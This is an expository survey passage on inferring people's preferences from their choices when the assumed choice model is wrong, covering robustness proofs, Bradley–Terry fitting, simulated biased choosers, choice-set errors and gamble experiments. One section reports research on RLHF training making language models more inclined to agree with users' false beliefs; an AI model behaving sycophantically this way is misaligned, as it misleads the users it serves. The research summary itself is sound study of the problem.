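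An assumed model is robust to a different way of choosing if an observer who relies on the model and has unlimited data always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. Skalse and Abate also require that the data always be possible under the assumed model. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the person always behaves as the assumed model would predict for some reward function equivalent to the true one. The table gives the consequences.

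| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The optimal model allows for no behaviour other than what it predicts, because it predicts the same behaviour for all reward functions with the same optimal policies.

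The Boltzmann model can match any policy that gives every action some chance, and it treats the most common action as the best. Suppose Ana chooses among three lunches by the constant-mismatch model with ε = 0.1, so she takes the two worse ones equally often. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model correctly identifies her favourite, which meets the weaker standard, but also concludes that she likes the other two equally. That fails the stronger standard, which the Boltzmann model can meet only if any error is a harmless one of scale.

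The maximum causal entropy model tolerates less because it assumes that people value having several good options. Suppose Ana can eat at a café or at a food hall with ten equally good stalls. A meal at any stall is worth 1 more to her than one at the café, and she is a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, so she goes to the hall 73 percent of the time. An onlooker who assumes maximum causal entropy with α = 1 attributes ln 10, or about 2.3, of the hall's appeal to the number of stalls, and so concludes that a meal at any stall is worth 1.3 less to her than one at the café. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a wrong α is the only error this model tolerates by the stronger standard, although α may be wrong by a different amount for each reward function.

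None of the three models is robust to wrong assumptions about the discount factor or about what actions lead to. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the result about discount factors somewhat surprising, because researchers often pick the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Suppose Ana can have one treat now, worth 1 to her, or another in three days, worth 2. If her discount factor is 0.7 a day, the later treat is worth 2 × 0.7³, or 0.686, when she chooses. An onlooker who knows her β and the value of the first treat can work out the 0.686 from how often she waits. But if the onlooker assumes a discount factor of 0.9, dividing by 0.9³ gives 0.94 for the later treat. The onlooker concludes that she likes it slightly less than the first one, although she likes it twice as much, and more data will only make the onlooker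 more certain of the wrong conclusion.

These standards are all-or-nothing, so a tiny error in the ranking counts as much as a complete reversal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove from both reward functions everything that potential shaping and the redistribution of reward between outcomes could have changed, rescale what remains to length one, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Hong and colleagues used the plain distance between reward functions in a 2022 theorem, but that distance can be large when one function is a scaled-up version of the other and tiny when the two rank policies in opposite orders.

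Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can still cause very large errors. This is a worst-case result, because they count a misspecification as harmful if it misleads the onlooker for even one of the reward functions under consideration. An onlooker who can exclude many reward functions in advance may be safer.

### When comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons whether or not people choose as it assumes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the resulting scores mean. They start from the share of comparisons that each answer wins, for each prompt and each pair of answers.

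A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if each answer can be given a positive number, like Zermelo's playing strength, so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. Suppose a beats b by 2 to 1 and b beats c by 3 to 1. The ratios multiply, so the model requires a to beat c by 6 to 1. If a beats c by only 3 to 1, no set of numbers fits all three pairs.

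The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to each prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. An answer's score is then ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is its share of the winners and p₋ its share of the losers. For example, a developer can have one language model write good answers and another write bad ones, and always record the first model's answer as the winner. An answer that makes up 40 percent of the first model's output and 10 percent of the second's scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The fit is perfect even though nobody has compared any answers, so a good fit is not evidence that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule.

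Maximum likelihood produces scores even when none fit the data exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, meaning the one with the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence across pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. For each pair, this divergence measures how much worse the fitted probability predicts the choices than the true probability would.

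Ana's three moods show why this weighting matters. She preferred soup to the sandwich, the sandwich to salad, and salad to soup, each two times in three. If the onlooker asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If 80 percent of the questions are about soup and the sandwich, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the scores rank soup first, salad second and the sandwich last. The fitted model predicts that she prefers soup to salad 57 percent of the time, but she prefers salad 67 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the questions are instead about the sandwich and salad, the sandwich comes first. Ana's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the rankings differ only because the onlooker asked about the pairs in different proportions.

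This problem disappears if the data fit a Bradley–Terry model. With enough data and a flexible enough scoring function, the fitted probabilities are then correct for every pair that people compared, even rarely. The problem arises when raters differ, or judge by unrecorded circumstances, in ways that no single set of scores can express.

### A fit that reverses an average

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why language models become more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs after training on human comparisons. It measures the raters' bias as the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, this average equals the average fitted reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, so a positive bias means that training will reward agreement.

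They use an example with four answers to show that this can fail when the model is wrong. Answers a and b agree with the user's false belief, while c and d correct it. The language model gives a 10 percent of the time, b 50 percent, c 30 percent and d 10 percent. The weight of each pair below is its share of the comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer.

| Agreeing answer against correcting answer | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Weight |
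|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| a against d | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% |
| b against c | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% |
| b against d | 98.0% | 3.89 | 20.8% |

The weighted average of the log-odds is +0.316, in favour of agreement. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than it gives the correcting ones.

The cause is a cycle in which raters prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent, and c to b 64 percent. To match the first two figures, the model would have to give b odds of more than 800 to 1 over c, so it cannot match all three. When all six pairs are included, b against c makes up 47 percent of the comparisons between different answers and b against d only 16 percent. The fitted model therefore gives b a 58 percent chance of beating d.

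Agreeing answers win only 48.4 percent of the comparisons in the table, so by that measure the raters slightly favour correction, which matches the fitted rewards. The average log-odds is positive only because b beats d by such a wide margin. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that the fit got the raters' preferences backwards. When no single set of scores fits the choices, different ways of averaging them can give different answers about which group people prefer.

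Shapira and colleagues also prove that the fitted gap must be positive if the bias is positive and large enough compared with the model's average error on these pairs. But even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, a group can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat every correction 70 percent of the time, and the tenth loses about 3,000 times for each win. Agreeing answers win 63 percent of comparisons, but the tenth answer's score is 8 below that of the corrections, which pulls the average for agreeing answers just below the average for corrections.

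### What uncertain decisions reveal

Some choices reveal more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. A doctor who minimises expected loss therefore treats whenever q is at least c.

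If every test result were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with very different values would make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then estimate c reliably, however many decisions it used. When cases are uncertain, the onlooker can look for the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who starts treating at 20 percent has c = 0.2, and so considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment.

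To find c to within an error of e, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the onlooker needs about

ln(2/δ) ÷ (p × e)

decisions, where p measures how densely patients' probabilities cluster around the threshold. If these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1 and 74 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95 percent probability. If only a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, the onlooker needs 738.

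The proof covers single decisions between two options. It assumes that the onlooker knows the true probability for each patient given what the doctor saw, and that the doctor minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax this last assumption for doctors who use only some of the information, such as blood pressure and heart rate, but decide as well as they can with it. If the onlooker doesn't know which information the doctor uses, the proof needs another technical condition and many more observed decisions.

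The result doesn't cover random slips, and a single slip may leave no threshold that fits all the decisions. Misjudged probabilities are another problem. A doctor who treats at 30 percent but mistakes a 20 percent risk for a 30 percent one looks like a doctor with c = 0.2. The onlooker would think she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true figure is 2.3. The result assumes most of the planner in advance, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's.

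### Learning from someone who is still learning

People often choose before they know what they like. Someone new to cinema may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and an observer who assumes every ticket reflects a stable preference will misread the early ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer in such cases.

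The first assumption is only that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The onlooker can then identify a best option, or one nearly as good, by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than her own. But the onlooker is not guaranteed to learn anything more. For example, a viewer who always watches thrillers has no regret whether she finds comedies just as good or hates them.

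The second kind of learner keeps making informative mistakes. At each step she chooses according to the Boltzmann model, using her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. The onlooker counts how often she has taken each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies under the model. If she has chosen thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent, and β = 1, the inferred rewards are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, scaled to sum to zero. Her early experiments distort these figures, but the distortion shrinks as the record grows.

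Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the onlooker's average error shrinks towards zero, provided no option becomes vanishingly rare. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the onlooker's average error falls to roughly a tenth when there are a hundred times as many choices. They extend the result to series of choices in which one action affects the next by estimating Q-values instead of rewards.

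For this to work, the onlooker must know β, which has to stay constant, and the sum of the rewards. The learner must try every option at least once, and the guarantee weakens as her least common choice becomes rarer. Her estimates must also approach the truth quickly enough, a condition that can easily fail for a real viewer. If she sees two dull documentaries and wrongly decides she dislikes the genre, she may hardly ever watch another, and the onlooker will record her mistaken guess as her taste.

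## Simulated choosers and the cost of a wrong choice model

An onlooker who assumes the wrong discount factor will misjudge how much Ana likes the later treat. The proofs show that such errors can happen, but not how large they usually are or how many choices it takes for them to matter. Researchers estimate both by simulation. They program a simulated chooser with a reward function and a way of erring, record its choices, and then infer the reward function from those choices, using either the right choice model or a wrong one. Because they know the true reward function, they can measure the error in each estimate.

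In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why they simulated people instead of recruiting them. An experimenter can't assign a bias to someone, and real people have several at once. The experimenter also doesn't know what a participant really values, and finding out would require the same assumptions about error that the experiment is meant to test.

A simulation can show how a particular kind of mistake in choosing affects an estimate, but not whether people make that mistake. It also makes inference easier than it would be with real people, because the true reward function is normally among the candidates and the observer usually knows exactly what each action leads to. Most of the simulated people in these studies perform tasks no more complicated than crossing a small grid.

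### Biases that reveal more than perfect choice

Chan and colleagues started from a perfect planner's Q-values, which count both immediate and later rewards, and changed one part of the calculation at a time. This gave them eight kinds of biased chooser.

| Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how reliably actions have their usual outcomes |
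| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and gives losses a different weight from gains |
| Extremal bias | Judges a course of action by its best moment instead of its total |
| Myopia, in three versions | Discounts the future too steeply, ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps, or discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

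Chan and colleagues first used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations and two actions. The rewards in three of the situations were unknown and could each take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The onlooker saw 3, 15 or 30 actions and knew the person's bias and its strength. They scored the result by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, an onlooker who learns nothing has a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16, and one who becomes certain of the truth has a log loss of 0.

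With 30 actions, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the biased person revealed more than a perfect chooser. Optimism did best, followed by illusion of control and by Boltzmann noise with β = 10. At the best-performing strength of illusion of control, the person believed that an action's possible outcomes were almost equally likely, which is nearly the opposite of what the name suggests. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, which favours the biases in the comparison.

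An imperfect planner's behavior can reveal more about her rewards than a perfect planner's, because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under different reward functions. In one example, a person on an icy grid can reach a distant reward worth 4 or a nearer one. A perfect planner takes a detour around a hole to the distant reward whether the nearer one is worth 1 or 0. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so an observer can learn something about its value from her path.

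Chan and colleagues also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth θ, a whole number from 1 to n, and the other is worth 0. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, so its choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann chooser takes the second with probability 1/(1 + exp(βθ)), which is different for every θ. Thurstone's method of measuring distances depends on the same fact. The proof assumes that the onlooker knows the probability of the second action exactly, but estimating it in practice can take a lot of data. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser takes the second action 1.8 percent of the time if θ = 4 and 0.7 percent of the time if θ = 5. Telling these apart at odds of 20 to 1 takes several hundred choices on average.

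The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, in which a car had to merge into a lane containing two slower cars. The task was to infer which of four candidate weights the driver placed on speed. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, all four weights produced the same kind of merge, and the log loss was 1.383, almost exactly the ln 4 expected from guessing uniformly among them. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690. A driver who cared enough about speed then left the road to overtake the car in front, which was poor driving but gave evidence about the weight.

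### What happens when the onlooker misses the bias

These gains depend on the onlooker knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues next had the onlooker assume a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. This harmed inference much more than any correctly modelled bias did, and the onlooker could do worse than if it had ignored the choices and kept the prior.

For example, a myopic person takes a small nearby reward because the larger one is beyond her planning horizon. The onlooker thinks she considered both, and concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one.

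Part of the damage may come from the high assumed β, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An onlooker who gives the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand has a log loss of 6.9, well above the 4.16 of an onlooker who learns nothing.

In many cases, the onlooker's estimates were much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann noise. Even mistaking one kind of myopia for the other (a fixed horizon or steep discounting) was better than leaving myopia out.

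### How fast reward errors grow with model errors

A choice model that is roughly right about a person's biases can still lead to large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and give a condition under which small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the reward error by the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

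The negative result covers actions that can vary continuously, such as turning a dial to any position between 0 and 1. For any assumed model and any record of choices, there is a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true parameters are so far from the estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

We can construct this person by starting with the assumed model and picking a reward function far from the one the observer will infer. Under that reward function alone, we make the person more likely to choose dial positions very close to the recorded ones. The intervals around the recorded positions are so narrow that this change hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, but it makes those positions much more probable under the chosen reward function. An observer who knew about the change would therefore infer that reward function,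 while an observer who didn't would infer a very different one.

Such a person is very unlikely to exist. The fondness has to match positions the onlooker happened to see, and the intervals are so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a position inside them. Hong and colleagues themselves call the construction adversarial.

For the positive result, let D be the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, given the person's true reward function and in the situations the person actually reaches. Then

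expected squared error ≤ 2D/c

where c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the reward parameters change. The reasoning is simple when there is plenty of data.

1. At the true parameters, the wrong model's average log-likelihood is lower than the true model's by D.
2. No model can predict the person better than the true one, so changing the parameters can recover at most D.
3. If the curvature is at least c everywhere, parameters at a distance d from the best-fitting ones lose at least cd²/2.
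4. The true parameters therefore satisfy cd²/2 ≤ D, which gives the bound.

The condition that c be positive is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a parameter has started to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid in which the condition fails. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk about this work, Dragan (2023) said the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

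The guarantee can be weak even when the condition holds. Suppose the onlooker uses a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to infer the gap between two options. The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.018 at a gap of 4, where the choice is nearly certain. If the candidate gaps go up to 4, the bound is about 113 times D.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, and these bounds can be even looser. If the onlooker assumes a discount factor of 0.98 but the person's is 0.97, with five actions and rewards of at most 3, the bound on D is 500. A bound this loose allows almost any error, so it is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that inference is not robust to a wrong discount factor.

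The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. The onlooker had to infer the goal's value from the choices of a person who either underestimated that chance or was short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the model's divergence from the person's behaviour. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. There the onlooker had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated players who either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game.

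They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate all ten served as the true chooser. The onlooker's model was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal player, and the reward error fell as the program's share rose. This is weaker evidence about real people than it sounds, because increasing the program's share moves the model directly towards the true chooser, whereas a psychologist who improves a model of human error may correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it.

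### Fitting β to people who are not Boltzmann choosers

An onlooker who can't identify a person's bias might still be able to measure how unreliable her choices are. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen β can substitute for a model of the bias. Their simulated people crossed a ten-by-ten grid of squares in four colours, and each colour had its own reward. The onlooker inferred these rewards from five answers, using either a β of 1, a β fitted through calibration, or an exact model of the bias. They measured regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the result of acting at random.

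The fitted β reduced regret when people with myopia or extremal bias demonstrated routes. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the exact model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Fitting β did not help when people were optimistic. At some extreme strengths of optimism and myopia, all the candidate reward functions fitted the person's behaviour about equally well, and no value of β could separate them.

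β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should request. Demonstrations are usually more informative than comparisons, but Ghosal and colleagues found the opposite when β was low, even if it was equally low for both. A careless person choosing among thousands of routes will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a robot can choose a comparison in which either answer reveals something. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping the robot and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three did worse, largely because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback.

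The study with seven people gave a similar result. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the piece move six squares a second and keep sliding unless the participant pressed a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour. Fitting β instead of fixing it at 1 improved the estimates from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials include five from each person and trials from the same person are not independent.

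A separate β for each kind of feedback still treats every answer of that kind as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that β should also depend on the responses a person is judging, because a cognitive bias may affect judgments of some responses and not others.

Bajgar and colleagues tested what happens when the onlooker assumes the wrong β for a demonstrator who really is a Boltzmann chooser. They picked four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, and tried every combination of true and assumed value with 30 random seeds. The onlooker saw 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They measured how much less probability the onlooker's model gave to the best action than the demonstrator did.

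With little data, the onlooker predicted actions best when it assumed a lower β, meaning a noisier demonstrator, than the true one. This advantage faded as demonstrations accumulated, as it did with Tom's choice of trains, and the correct β then explained the variation better. Overall, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. The test measures predictions of actions, so it doesn't show that a low β also gave the best estimate of the rewards.

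### Options the person never had

An observer can have the right β and still be wrong about which options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

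They sort such errors by how the assumed choice set compares with the real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. In their simulations, a person crossed one of four grids containing lava and a goal, and demonstrated the best route in her choice set. They ran 24 cases for each class of error. Regret is the reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the real choice set, so a lucky error can make it negative.

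| Class | Assumed choice set, compared with the real one | Could the person take the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Each contains options the other lacks | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Each contains options the other lacks | No | 2.059 |

Swapping the two choice sets turns A1 into A2 and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. The error can still help or harm in any single case.

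The high average for B3 depends on a few extreme cases. A single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it, and the average is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero. A more convincing reason to think B3 can be very harmful is that the assumed set may contain only routes that are better than the one the person took. Her choice then looks like the worst available, and the robot infers the opposite of her values.

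Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set because it is more likely to include some worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee.

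The proof assumes a person who always makes the best choice available to her. If the robot assumes too small a set of options but the set includes her choice, that choice is still the best in the set, so the robot never rules out her true values. At worst, it learns nothing. If the assumed set is too large, it may contain a better option that she did not have, and the robot can become certain of the wrong values.

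A small calculation shows how the two recommendations fit together. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions, one that gives −1 for each quarter of the cup spilled and one that gives +1. The woman can spill 75 or 100 percent of the cup, and she spills 75. With β = 1, her demonstration shifts the odds as follows.

| Spills the robot assumes she could have chosen | Class of error | Effect of one demonstration on the odds |
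|---|---|---|
| 75 or 100 percent | None | 2.7 to 1 for keeping the cup upright |
| 75 percent only | A1 | None |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent | B2 | 7.4 to 1 for spilling |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent | B3 | 20 to 1 for spilling |

Adding the 100 percent spill to the last set reduces the error, as Freedman and colleagues' advice implies. But removing the movements she can't make, as Jonnavittula and Losey recommend, reduces it more. Both remedies make her choice look better compared with the alternatives. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot generates the alternatives itself by making noisier or simpler versions of her demonstration, most of which spill more coffee than she did. Waiting for her to reveal her limits would take too long. If she can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and strongly prefers tilting it (β = 5), the chance that she flips it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most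 29 percent.

The two papers' results also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too small a choice set makes the robot too cautious, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot overconfident. This is probably because the proof assumes a perfect chooser, while the simulated robot used the Boltzmann model. Under that model, choosing a route is weaker evidence when the set includes near-copies of it, as with the three similar paths around an obstacle. Leaving out the copies can therefore make the robot more confident.

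### Whether to assume more error than there is

A low β and a small choice set both make each choice weaker evidence, which protects the onlooker when data are scarce. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reach a similar conclusion about people who may be trying to teach. A pedagogic person chooses actions to inform the robot, while a literal person just does the task. A robot that assumes it is being taught will see messages in a literal person's actions that the person never intended. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, the literal interpretation is more robust to being wrong, and their data from people support this.

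Assuming extra noise does not correct a systematic error, though. If the robot assumes the woman with the coffee could have spilled any amount, each demonstration multiplies the odds that she wants to spill it by exp(2β). Halving β only doubles the number of demonstrations the robot needs to reach the same wrong conclusion. With β = 0.5, ten demonstrations produce odds of 22,000 to 1.

Calibration would stop this. If someone told her to keep the cup upright, she would still spill 75 percent, which is more than the 50 percent average for a movement picked randomly from the robot's list. The best-fitting non-negative β would therefore be zero, and the robot would learn nothing from her demonstrations. To learn that she wants the cup upright, it needs a better model of what she can do.

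## Experiments on when people's choices depart from their preferences

A simulated person errs in whatever way the researcher programs, so we need experiments with people to find out which choice model describes them. Many of these experiments use gambles, because the researcher can set the odds and prizes exactly and pay participants according to what they choose. The results suggest that how often people choose against their preferences depends on how much more desirable one option is than another, but also on how easily they can compare the options and on what else is available.

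### Asking the same question twice

People who choose between the same two gambles twice often choose differently the second time. Wilcox (2008) notes in *Stochastically more risk averse* that this happens even when only minutes pass and nothing relevant changes. Reversal rates between 15 and 30 percent are common. If a person errs independently with probability ε on each choice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2ε(1 − ε). Under that assumption, these reversal rates imply error rates of about 8 to 18 percent.

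How the reversal rate varies across questions can show which choice model is right, though the overall rate doesn't. If the chance of a mismatch between choice and preference is constant, people should reverse themselves equally often on easy and hard questions. If noise is added to each gamble's utility, as in the probit model, reversals should happen mostly when the gambles are about equally good. Random-preference models, in which a person's attitude to risk varies but she makes no errors, predict no reversals when one gamble is better whatever her attitude to risk.

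Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used 23 data sets containing several thousand choices to test expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. They assumed that every choice had the same probability of departing from the person's preference. The theory fitted better when both gambles offered the same prizes at different odds, and poorly when the prizes differed. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, assumed normally distributed noise in the difference between the gambles' utilities. They asked 80 people 100 questions and repeated the questions several days later. After each session, they picked one question at random and paid the person according to the gamble they had chosen. For many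 participants, they couldn't show that more complicated theories were better than expected utility.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, combined both error models with each of nine theories of how people value gambles, and fitted the 18 combinations to the data from those 80 people. Constant mismatch generally fitted better, but people differed greatly. In the first session, for example, the nine best-fitting combinations for participants 3 and 4 all used constant mismatch, while eight of the nine best for participant 2 added noise to utility. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for a single best error model for everyone would be seriously misleading.

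Part of constant mismatch's overall advantage may also come from the scoring. Participants could prefer either gamble or say they were indifferent. The constant-mismatch formula counts both indifference and a preference for the wrong gamble as mistakes, so it only has to predict whether a mistake occurs. The noise model has to predict which of the three answers the person gives, which is harder and lowers its likelihood.

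*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) used another experiment that asked each question twice and reached a different conclusion. Constant mismatch generally performed poorly. Models that add noise to utility predicted more violations of *dominance* than occurred. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some, as a 50 percent chance of $10 dominates a 45 percent chance of $10. These two gambles differ by only 50 cents in average winnings, so if utility equals dollars, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that people will choose the worse one 38 percent of the time. People in the experiment seldom chose dominated gambles. Random-preference models predict that they never do, which is more accurate but still incorrect.

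Because each model fails in some cases, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared combinations of all three in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, using two samples of 46 people. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) report that models in this line of research fit best when they include both varying preferences and errors in responding.

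### Noise that looks like a taste

When a person's preferences vary and she also makes errors, her most common choice can contradict her average preference. Bhatia and Loomes give the example of someone choosing between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10. Her utility for x dollars is x^α, so she is risk averse and prefers the $5 when α is below 1, and prefers the gamble when α is above 1. If α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, it averages 0.9 and she prefers the $5 60 percent of the time. But if she errs according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she chooses the gamble more often than the $5.

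| α when she chooses | Utility gap in favour of the gamble | Chance that she takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| 1.4 | 3.04 | 0.95 |

When she prefers the gamble, she may prefer it strongly and take it almost every time, but when she prefers the $5, her preference is always slight, so she often takes the gamble by mistake. Bhatia and Loomes calculate that she takes the gamble 53 percent of the time, so someone who judged by her most common choice would think she liked risk.

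Noise can also look like a fondness for long shots. Many people prefer a 1 percent chance of $10 to a certain 10 cents, which is the gamble's average payout. The usual explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight. But suppose someone weights probabilities correctly on average, with some variation from one choice to the next. With the amount of variation Bhatia and Loomes assume, the gamble's value to her ranges from almost nothing to $1.17. The variation can therefore raise that value by more than a dollar but lower it by at most 10 cents, so she takes the gamble more often than not.

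A model that leaves out the variation can misestimate people's preferences even when it is fitted to many choices. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people with both kinds of noise, then estimated their attitudes to risk with a model that allowed only for errors in responding. Risk-neutral people and some who mildly liked risk appeared risk averse. Very risk-averse people appeared less averse than they were. The estimates were accurate when the fitted model included both kinds of noise.

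Comparisons between people can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a man takes the $10 gamble 53 percent of the time and a woman takes it 47 percent of the time. If his preferences vary as in the example and hers are fixed, his average α is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95, so he is more risk averse than she is, even though he takes the gamble more often.

### Choices and stated prices

Researchers can also ask people what a gamble is worth to them, and the answers often conflict with their choices. In experiments of a kind Lichtenstein and Slovic introduced in 1971, people compare a high chance of a moderate prize with a low chance of a large one. Many choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Some researchers have concluded that people construct their preferences to suit each question, in which case there would be no stable preferences to infer from their choices.

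*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* shows that noise alone can produce such conflicts. Suppose everyone prefers the safer gamble, but people make more errors when stating prices than when choosing. They might choose the safer gamble 80 percent of the time but price it higher only 60 percent of the time, even though their preferences never change. The most basic form of the paper's definition of stable preferences requires only that each person favours the same gamble more than half the time in both tasks.

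The paper applies this reasoning to 323 experiments from earlier research and to 424 from two recent studies in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In 70 to 80 percent of the experiments, people seemed more risk averse when choosing than when stating valuations. But under the strictest of several sets of assumptions about noise and differences between people, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

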